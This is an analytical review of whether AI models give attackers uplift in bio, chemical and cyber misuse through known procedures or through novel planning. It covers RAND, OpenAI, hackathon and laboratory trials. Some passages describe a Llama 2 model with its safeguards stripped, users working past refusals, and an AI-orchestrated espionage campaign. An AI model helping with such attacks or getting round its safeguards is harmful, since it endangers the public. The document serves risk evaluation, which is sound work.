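# Are known procedures enough? AI misuse in biology, chemistry and cyberattack without novel planning

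## The argument and the terms it uses

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to do harm. Most concern is about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. People worry most about fields in which a small group could hurt many others, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer networks. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities in these fields, and government institutes in Britain and the United States have also run tests.

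People who study AI misuse disagree about how a model would help an attacker, and therefore about what such tests should look for. One side thinks the danger is mainly that a model can find existing procedures, explain them and adapt them to the attacker's circumstances. The other side thinks that attackers seldom failed for lack of a procedure, and that they fail because real projects go wrong in ways that take long, flexible planning to fix. Planning benchmarks test whether a model can produce a valid sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. If the first side is right, a poor score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model is safe.

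### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with an AI system than with the tools available without it, such as web search. A chatbot that gives a correct procedure provides no uplift to someone who would have found the same procedure with a search engine in ten minutes. What the same actor would have achieved without the AI system is usually called the counterfactual baseline. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, use "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds beyond existing tools.

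*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, illustrates how much the baseline can change a verdict. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with ordinary internet search, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Across domains, the specialists rated the instructions in some model-assisted plans on a par with an expert's. Yet the study confirmed a material gain over internet search only in the radiological domain. An assessor who looked only at the quality of the instructions would have found the results much more alarming.

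Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the British government's AI safety institute ties the term to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely uses it, has meant the improvement of one model version over another. Baselines also differ. Gupta and colleagues compare against public tools, whereas *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares against a world in which attackers have no useful AI. It also divides uplift by effect into efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack works), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to go after bigger or better-defended victims). A model could greatly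 increase the number of attacks without making them more likely to work.

### Retrieval, adaptation and novel planning

Retrieval means supplying a procedure that already exists in public or expert knowledge, whether the model learned it in training or found it by searching. A model that gives a first-time baker a standard bread recipe is doing retrieval. Adaptation means fitting a known procedure to particular equipment, targets or errors without changing its basic method. The model does this if it changes the recipe's temperature and quantities because the baker's oven runs hot and the only tin is too small. Novel planning means constructing a course of action that no available procedure supplies. The model does this if the baker has no oven, no yeast and only a flour that nobody has ever made into a loaf, and it works out a way to make bread with what there is.

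Computer scientists made similar distinctions long before language models. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* describes programs that plan from a library of old plans. Retrieval there means finding a plan that worked in similar circumstances and perhaps renaming a few items in it. Adaptation means adding, removing or reordering steps until the plan reaches the new goal. This definition of adaptation is broader than the baker's, because a program allowed to add and reorder steps without limit can end up with a different method.

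Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into written instructions, such as a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough. Much of the argument about biology depends on how large a barrier the need for tacit knowledge is.

### The retrieval view

The retrieval view is the claim that retrieval and adaptation account for most misuse uplift, so novel planning is not needed for serious harm. Its premises are these:

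1. Attackers have done serious harm with known methods.
2. Most people who would like to do such harm lack access to those methods, or lack the skill to use them.
3. Language models supply the methods and enough of the skill.
4. Uplift therefore does not have to wait for models capable of novel planning.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Peppin and colleagues mention the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters in the United States as attacks that shaped the rules on biological risk, and both came well before language models. The argument depends on the second premise more than it seems to, because a model adds nothing by supplying methods that would-be attackers can already find and follow.

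The main dispute is over the third premise's claim about skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this claim for work done on a computer. It found that access to models substantially raised novices' performance, often to expert level or above, on tasks that included troubleshooting laboratory procedures on paper. The evidence for work done by hand is more disputed. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that this may create a false sense of security.

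Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expressed the retrieval view in June 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he said the world had not yet reached the point of entirely unknown, newly created biological threats, and added: "We are more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with." OpenAI called this danger "novice uplift", meaning that people without a background in biology become able to do potentially dangerous things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) makes a similar point about computer security, reporting that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive capability from its models. Both statements describe the models of 2025 and come from a company with an interest in how its products look, although Heidecke's was a warning.

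The retrieval view contains two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that serious harm is possible without novel planning, which follows almost immediately from the first premise. The stronger claim is that retrieval and adaptation account for *most* uplift. No list of old attacks can establish this, because it is a claim about quantities.

### The planning view

The planning view is the claim that the steps which stop most attackers require long, adaptive planning, so uplift stays limited until models can do it. It too has premises:

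1. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds.
2. Written procedures cover the expected case. Real laboratories and real networks depart from it, so at some point the attacker meets a problem that the procedure does not mention.
3. Most attackers who fail do so at these points, where they must notice that something has gone wrong, find the cause and rearrange everything that comes after.
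4. A model that supplies procedures but cannot sustain this kind of planning leaves the hardest steps about as hard as before.
5. Uplift therefore stays limited until models can plan in this way.

Peppin and colleagues provide much of the argument's framework, though they do not put it in terms of planning. They argue that access to information is typically only an early stage in a biological attack, which also requires materials, equipment and specialist training, so assessors should examine the whole chain rather than a model's knowledge of biology alone. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, states the fourth premise more precisely. He says planning requires both knowledge of the available actions and standard recipes, and the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan that will run without one step spoiling another. He held that the language models of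 the time were good at the first, and that many people mistakenly thought they were good at the second. The essay is about GPT-4 and its predecessors, so its assessment of ability is out of date, but the distinction is still useful.

The third premise needs the most evidence and has had the least. A novice who contaminates every sample has failed for lack of tacit knowledge, and even a perfect planner advising by chat might not help. The same is true of a person who cannot get materials. These failures show that information is not enough, but they do not show that planning was missing. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, ask for studies that separately measure information gathering, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Without separate measurements, almost any disappointing laboratory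 result can be mistaken for evidence of the planning view.

### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept that models are good at supplying procedures and that attacks seldom go entirely to plan. They disagree about whether to call the response to a surprise retrieval or planning. Suppose a baker's dough does not rise. A model suggests old yeast or a cold kitchen, the baker checks, and the second loaf comes out well. Defenders of the retrieval view will point out that every baking manual lists these causes. Defenders of the planning view will answer that somebody still had to notice the problem, choose between explanations and change the next attempt.

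Real cases often fall on this line. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI phishing and scripting support* found no sign that its model had taken a group of attackers beyond "well-documented public techniques", but listed "quicker adjustments when something failed" among the advantages the attackers sought. Under the definitions above, those adjustments are adaptation if the basic method stayed the same. But a long enough series of them, each depending on the last, is what attackers lack according to the planning view.

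In the worst case, modifying an old plan is no easier than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved this in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, which treats planning as a formal problem with a set of facts, a list of actions that each need some facts and change others, a starting state and a goal. They also proved that a planner required to keep as much of the old plan as possible can face a harder problem than one that starts afresh. Liberatore, in *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning*, dropped that requirement and found that a known plan still may not help, even when the new situation differs from the old in a single fact.

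A baking example illustrates the proof. A baker's old plan has one step, "buy a loaf at the shop", which works only if the shop is open. If the shop is now shut and the baker can't open it, that one change makes the old plan useless, and the baker has to solve the whole problem of making bread. Liberatore also proved that small changes to the start or the goal become easy to handle if the right extra information is stored with the plan. These are worst-case results about an abstract puzzle, and in practice repairing a plan is often quicker than replacing it. But they show that starting from a known procedure doesn't guarantee that a task is simple. They also suggest that a model that can explain what usually goes wrong, as well as provide the recipe, may be much more useful to a novice than the recipe alone.

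In computer attacks, a further question is who does the planning. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps with little human direction. Scaffolding is the code around the model that gives it tools, stores its progress and decides which task comes next. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attackers' capability to the "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation", which sounds like the retrieval view. But it also describes a system that adjusted later requests to what it had discovered, while people approved the most important moves. In such a case, the plan is partly in the model, partly in code that a human wrote and partly in the human's head, so the success of the whole arrangement is poor evidence about any one of them.

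With loose definitions, no result could count against either view. If every response to a surprise counts as adaptation, any attack fits the retrieval view, because almost every single action resembles something already written down. If every adjustment counts as planning, a failed attack shows that the model could not plan and a successful one shows that it could, so the planning view fits any result too. The test should therefore be fixed before looking at the result. A response is adaptation if it comes from a manual, a public source or an expert's usual remedies and the basic method stays the same, and it is novel planning if no available procedure supplies it. The number of linked decisions that the model made without help is measured separately. A long chain of familiar remedies supports the retrieval view on novelty and the planning view on length, and it is better to record both than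 to argue over the label.

Even then, an observer may be unable to tell recall from invention. Kambhampati compares the problem to an interview question that every candidate has rehearsed, so that a good answer is now weak evidence of reasoning. The difference doesn't matter to the victim of an attack, but it matters for forecasting, because a model that relies on recall should perform worse as the situation becomes less familiar.

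### The chain model

Risk modellers often treat an attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, whose larger subject is the danger levels at which AI laboratories promise extra safeguards, write the chance of success as a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability that one step succeeds, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

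A hypothetical attack, with invented numbers, has five steps. Three are knowledge steps, where the actor needs to find and understand a procedure, and each succeeds half the time. Two are adaptive steps, where the actor has to cope with something unexpected, and each succeeds one time in five.

| Invented case | Each of 3 knowledge steps | Each of 2 adaptive steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
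| No AI system | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Better knowledge only | 0.9 | 0.2 | about 0.029 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Better adaptation only | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.031 |
| Both improvements | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 0.18 |

The third row illustrates the planning view. However good the model's knowledge becomes, success cannot rise above 0.2 × 0.2, or one attempt in twenty-five. The second row supports the retrieval view, because better knowledge makes success nearly six times as likely without any help on the adaptive steps. A low ceiling is compatible with a large relative uplift, and an attacker who can afford many attempts may not mind the ceiling.

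The table also shows a problem with the word "most" in the retrieval view. Suppose both improvements happen, and the chance rises from 0.005 to about 0.18. If better knowledge comes first, it adds 0.024 and better adaptation then adds 0.153. If adaptation comes first, it adds 0.026 and knowledge then adds 0.151. Whichever comes second accounts for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues divide up the uplift in their own models with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order. That is a reasonable convention, but when the two improvements multiply, the question of which one was "really" responsible has no answer.

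How much a model's knowledge helps depends largely on the attacker. Another invented actor is experienced and copes well with surprises (0.8 on each adaptive step) but doesn't know this particular method (0.1 on each knowledge step). Raising the knowledge steps to 0.9 increases this actor's chance of success from under 0.001 to about 0.47. Chan and colleagues expect a similar pattern in practice. People with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers, and organised groups can act on information where a lone actor gets stuck. The retrieval view could therefore be right about trained groups while the planning view is right about beginners working alone.

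The model is crude. Analysts usually estimate each step separately, although the formula does not assume that the steps are independent, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own figures neglect correlation between stages. People who can manage one hard step are more likely to manage the next, so multiplying average success rates can make the whole attack look less likely than it is. Some stages can also be completed by more than one route. If either of two independent routes is enough, with chances p and q, the stage succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), so two routes at 0.2 each give 0.36. An AI model that only looks up a second known route can therefore raise the chance of success at a step that seemed to require planning.

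A deeper limit is that the chain is fixed before the calculation begins, so the model leaves out a planner who finds a different, shorter chain. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss help with strategy, which could change how many people attack and how often, and that entirely novel threats would need another approach. Chain models can therefore measure help with known attacks reasonably well, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether help with unknown attacks matters more.

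### What each view predicts

Some studies give one group a model and another only a search engine. If the retrieval view is correct, the model group should do better at the task itself, in the laboratory as well as on paper. If the planning view is correct, the gains should be largest in written plans and early steps and should shrink where the work departs from the instructions. A model group that did no better even at finding and understanding procedures would be strong evidence against the retrieval view, at least for that model and those participants.

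Records of real attacks offer another way to test the two views. If the retrieval view is right, they should show people using published methods and familiar tools better than they could before. Familiar methods alone are not enough evidence, since attackers also used them before AI; the records must show an improvement over that baseline. If the planning view is right, intrusions should stall at unusual or well-defended targets, or continue only when a human steps in. Lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network, is a good test because the attacker cannot know the layout in advance.

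Zero-days, software vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them, are the hardest test for the retrieval view. A model might find one by repeatedly applying known search techniques, which would be a new result from an old method. But if new methods came to account for more of attackers' added success than everything in the public record, the retrieval view could no longer claim that most of that success comes from known procedures. The weaker claim that serious harm does not require novelty would still hold.

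The two views also differ on what planning benchmarks should predict, and scores can settle this. If long, adaptive planning is the bottleneck, a model's score on a good planning test should predict how far it gets in a whole attack, even among models with equal knowledge of the field. If success depends mostly on retrieving and adapting known procedures, tests of knowledge and troubleshooting should predict it better, and planning scores should add little. The benchmark has to distinguish reusing old plans from replanning after an unexpected change. *PlanBench* (2022), an early example, scores the two separately.

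## Early exercises on pandemic pathogens, 2023–2024

The first public experiments on whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon took place in 2023 and early 2024. They used GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models that are now long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But people on both sides of the argument still cite the experiments, and later researchers designed studies with the faults of these early ones in mind.

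### A classroom and a hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest of these exercises, which took place over one hour in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people with no scientific training used chatbots to try to work out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, outlined how laboratories work with them and pointed the groups to published papers. The paper's findings are based on what each group reported at the end of the hour.

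The authors concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible" once scientists had credibly identified such agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training. A one-hour classroom exercise is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the authors describe the work in their methods section as a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment. The students could also search the web on their own devices, and no group attempted the task with a search engine alone, so the exercise cannot show what the chatbots added.

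The class tested retrieval. The students asked for existing knowledge and received it, but they never tried to use it, so they never had to adapt when something went wrong. The authors judged that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a pandemic if someone released it deliberately. They attributed the chatbots' failure to guide a novice to a pandemic more to the state of public knowledge than to the chatbots' abilities or safeguards. If they were right, a model that only retrieves is about as dangerous as the published literature allows, and a new publication could make it more dangerous without any change to the model's reasoning.

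Later that year, some of the same researchers organised a hackathon, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The 17 participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to find out whether a person could obtain the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) Meta had made public. One was the standard version. Outside developers had retrained the other to remove its safeguards, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers.

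Participants were supposed to state their pretended malicious purpose openly in every question, and 11 of the 17 did so. This rule was meant to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards, which would refuse anything dangerous. The standard version almost always refused, while the version with its safeguards removed almost always tried to answer.

The researchers then checked the chat logs against a private list of the key facts an attacker would need. No participant collected a complete set, though one came close. When the researchers themselves asked the stripped model for the missing facts, it could supply every one. They estimated that a user able to recognise the model's mistakes could complete the easiest path in half an hour. The participants lost considerable time to invented references and false facts.

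This gap between what the model could supply and what people got out of it is the most useful result of the hackathon. To get the information, users had to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers, and both are easier for someone who already knows the field. The extra training on virology papers made no appreciable difference to the model's accuracy.

Like the class, however, the hackathon had no group with only the web, which limits it as a measure of uplift. It compared a model that refuses with a model that answers, which shows what the safeguards were blocking. It also tested planning only slightly, because the researchers had mapped the possible paths beforehand and gave credit for finding pieces of them.

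### Comparisons with the internet

Mouton, Lucas and Guest's RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), added the missing comparison with teams that had no language model. It used 15 teams of three people, 12 of them in the main experiment. Each of its four invented scenarios had a different kind of attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a complete attack plan.

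Eight specialists graded the plans, four of them for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two grades into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 8 for biology and 2 for operations gets 4 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The formula lowers the score of a plan that is strong in one half and very weak in the other, which makes sense if an attack needs both.

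The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value for this difference was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. No plan scored near the range RAND called satisfactory.

Three extra teams had access to a model. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last. The other team was highly skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It got the highest score of all, 5.24, mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully, and the model hardly helped. Its first place is doubtful, since it had fewer graders and skipped a round of discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. But it was well ahead of every other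 team in its scenario, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model.

This exercise came closest of the early ones to measuring planning, because the teams had to choose an approach, fit the biology to the operation and make the plan coherent. But people did the planning, with the model as an assistant. Nobody carried out any part of a plan, so no team had to repair one after a failure in the laboratory, which is where most attackers would get stuck according to the planning view. RAND noted that execution would probably be harder than writing the plan.

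OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with a narrower aim. It had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, which covered the stages of creating a biological threat from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a real plan.

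Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10. Experts who used the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts who didn't, while the differences for students were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-4 also didn't make participants measurably faster or make the tasks seem easier to them.

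The experts in the trial used a special research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version, which sometimes refused. The trial therefore can't establish that experts benefit more from a model than students do.

The trial mainly measured retrieval, largely by design, because OpenAI chose to study access to information about known threats, which it considered a more immediate risk than help with new ones. Graders also scored innovation, and everyone scored low, with or without GPT-4. OpenAI suggested that participants relied on familiar techniques because they knew that these worked. Real attackers might well do the same, which would fit the retrieval view, but the tasks had known solutions, so participants had no reason to try anything else. The trial also didn't test adaptation, because participants had no chance to see an answer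 fail and then correct it.

### Whether public information can give uplift

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) had already set out the idea behind most of this work, that language models could give more people access to existing knowledge and capabilities. The obvious objection is that the knowledge was already available. *Propaganda or Science*, an online essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, made this argument at length against the MIT research and the policy papers that cited it.

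The essay sets two conditions for taking the danger seriously. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model provides something people cannot easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless, for example, if any encyclopaedia will do it. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that missing knowledge is a significant part of what stops people. The essay contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where censoring physics textbooks would achieve little because the main obstacle is getting refined uranium.

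In their paper, Gopal and colleagues addressed the objection that people could find the same information without the model. They did not claim that it was otherwise unattainable. People constantly ask chatbots for things they could look up, because a chatbot gathers material from many pages and explains it at the reader's level. In their view, this convenience changes what people do, since "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior."

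One of Sandbrink's examples, which 1a3orn quotes, concerns Aum Shinrikyo. The cult's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, yet one explanation for the failure of its biological programme is that he did not grasp the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. If so, he failed to understand a fact that was publicly available. Either a chatbot or a textbook might have corrected him, so the example can't settle whether chatbots teach such things better than search engines do, and Sandbrink left that question open.

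The publication of a procedure in a journal does not show that a particular actor would have found and understood it, so a model could in principle help by gathering and explaining published material. Only experiments can show how much this helps, and the early ones gave little evidence that it helps a great deal. If it did, GPT-4 should have saved OpenAI's participants time or made the work feel easier, and it did not appear to do either. They did open fewer web pages, which suggests that the model was partly replacing their searches. One RAND team said its model "just saves time", while another thought the model might have slowed it down. All these participants had some relevant education or experience, so the results do not show whether explanations would be more useful to people with less.

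Findings from OpenAI, an unexpected source, supported the critics' point about what blocks attacks. OpenAI reported that instructions and troubleshooting tips for dangerous work were easier to find online than it had expected. Since bioterrorism has nevertheless been rare, it inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be access to laboratories, or expertise in fields such as virology. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 in a database covering 50 years of terrorism, or about one in 5,800. But this rarity may reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability. And if expertise is the bottleneck, a model that supplies some of an expert's knowledge might ease it.

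Peppin and colleagues made the fullest sceptical case in a review that first appeared in December 2024. They judged that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. They criticised the MIT class for having no baseline, and pointed out that no study with an internet comparison had shown a statistically significant increase in risk. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but without enough detail to assess the claim. They also noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in most of the studies, so the results were less independent than they looked.

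The review by Peppin and colleagues was fair to the evidence of its time, but it shows only that nobody had demonstrated a substantial uplift, not that there was none. It also quotes an American government commission on biotechnology, which said in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they "do not provide new information" beyond the internet. That reasoning assumes that a model must provide new information to increase the risk significantly, which is the point in dispute.

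### Refusals, small samples and grades

One of RAND's two models refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to ordinary web searches. The other answered more freely, but its users needed time to get past its safeguards and check its facts. RAND's result may therefore reflect the safeguards of 2023 more than the models' underlying abilities. It is still useful for judging how much a public chatbot helps an ordinary user, but not what an attacker could do with a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI tried to address this problem, at least for the experts, by using a research version of GPT-4.

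The small samples are a more serious weakness. RAND's main comparison was between eight teams and four. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The data therefore cannot exclude a gain of 0.8 points, which would be large on a scale where the typical plan scored about 3.5. RAND said that it could have detected a change of about one point, and that confirming a difference as small as the one it observed would take ten times as many teams.

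OpenAI had 25 people in each arm, and its verdict of "not significant" depended partly on its use of the Bonferroni correction. Anyone who tests many differences at once will probably find a significant one by luck, so researchers often apply this correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.005. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed nothing else. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the correction was the main target of public criticism.

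The correction is standard practice, and picking the measure with the strongest result afterwards would have been worse. But it guards against false alarms, and in a test for catastrophic risk a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI acknowledged. The trial is best read as weak evidence of a small gain.

It is harder to say how much a small gain matters. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern and found that somewhat more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost all the tasks, though the difference was again not statistically significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not find this analysis reassuring, because the participants worked alone and briefly, while a real group could work together for a long time and learn by trial and error. RAND's teams did have colleagues and seven weeks, and their plans were still poor, but they had no chance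 to try anything out.

Scoring written plans also loses information. Walsh noted that RAND's plans might have been bad for very different reasons, which the scores don't show. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no marks for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer. This rule reflects how an early failure can stop everything after it, but it doesn't account for the chance that a real attacker might notice the mistake and correct it.

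Some of the apparent gain in completeness could come from differences in note-taking. Answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer, and OpenAI warned that people using only the internet may not have written down every detail they found. OpenAI described completeness as covering the "tacit information" needed for each step, but knowledge that a participant can write down is not tacit in the usual sense.

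### Changes in later studies

Later researchers kept the internet-only group but changed much of the rest of the design. Some moved from paper exercises to laboratory work, most notably in a 2025 trial with 153 novices, and others recruited experts for longer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used computer-based tasks but included troubleshooting, which requires adaptation as well as retrieval. Gupta and colleagues asked people for whole attack plans, as the early exercises had, but included non-biological attacks as well.

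Grading has changed as well, because specialists are expensive and can read only so many answers. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested an automatic grader on instructions a language model had written for common laboratory procedures. They said that its accuracy needed more rigorous study, and that they had yet to work out how its marking scheme should handle the order of steps. An automatic grader makes it cheap to test each new model, but grading a model's own instructions does not measure uplift.

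## A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The early exercises all produced written work. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site instead gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory, and scientists tested what they produced. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices with the best language models of the time were no more likely to finish the work than those with only the internet. The result surprised many specialists because the same generation of models was beating virologists on written tests.

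### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the kinds of work involved. Most were undergraduates. Half had backgrounds in biological subjects, about a third in other sciences and engineering, and the rest in the humanities and other fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models.

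The five tasks represented the laboratory work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, with micropipetting as a warm-up and RNA quantification as an extension. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself, and the trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones and work out how to use the equipment. They could try again as often as they liked.

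The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous exchanges. Refusals like those that hampered RAND's teams are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and Active Site had registered its main measure before the work began. However, it lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended, but before the analysts knew who had been in which group.

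| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did, compared with five people without them, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.759).

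The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059, and people with models finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider, 80% against 63%, and was significant (p = 0.025). This is some evidence of a real benefit, but it is weaker than a p-value of 0.025 would normally be, because Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks and in two ways.

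### What nine completions can rule out

Nine completions are too few to estimate the ratio between the groups' success rates precisely. If three more people with models had finished, their success rate would have been 1.4 times the internet group's instead of 0.8 times. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, this interval corresponds to a success rate between 1.6% and 17% with a model. The trial therefore counts against the models of 2025 tripling a novice's chances, but it cannot show whether they doubled or halved them.

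Active Site expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and the specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were far too high. Four of the 77 people in the model group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. But the forecasters also predicted that the model group would succeed a little over twice as often as the internet group, and that ratio is inside the trial's interval. The trial therefore doesn't show whether they were wrong about how much a model helps. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

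The results also support the warning that multiplying average success rates can underestimate the chance of completing a whole project. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so those who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished everything. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, multiplying their rates would give the share who finished, about 3% with models and 2% without. The actual shares were roughly twice as high with models and three times as high without, because people who succeeded at one of these hard tasks were more likely to succeed at the other.

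Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one analysis, which allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. They estimated that access to a model multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the analysis is sound, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even some harm, although the probability of a benefit is about 86% in this analysis. The result is therefore more useful as a guess at the size of the effect than as proof that there is one.

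The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final completion of molecular cloning. These 21 leads are not separate pieces of evidence, because a group that gets more people started on a task will tend to stay ahead at every later step, whether or not the model helps there. An analysis of how far people got on each task put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%. Getting further without finishing is worth little to an attacker unless more time would have led to success.

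### Better answers on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from the same month, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Its 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, with or without models similar to those in the laboratory trial. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times. The study reports that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. By either measure, the gain was well above the top of the pooled laboratory estimate.

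One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, in which respondents must pick out every correct statement from a list about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on test questions from their own specialities, which did much to raise expectations of the models. In the novice study, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the test, experts without models 22.2%, and novices with models 27.7%. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three sets for which the study had expert scores.

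Yet the models often did better without the novices. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of hard academic questions, on which novices using models clearly beat the models alone, although a few participants had found some of the questions online. About nine in ten of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, so refusals probably don't explain much of why novices using models often scored lower than the models alone.

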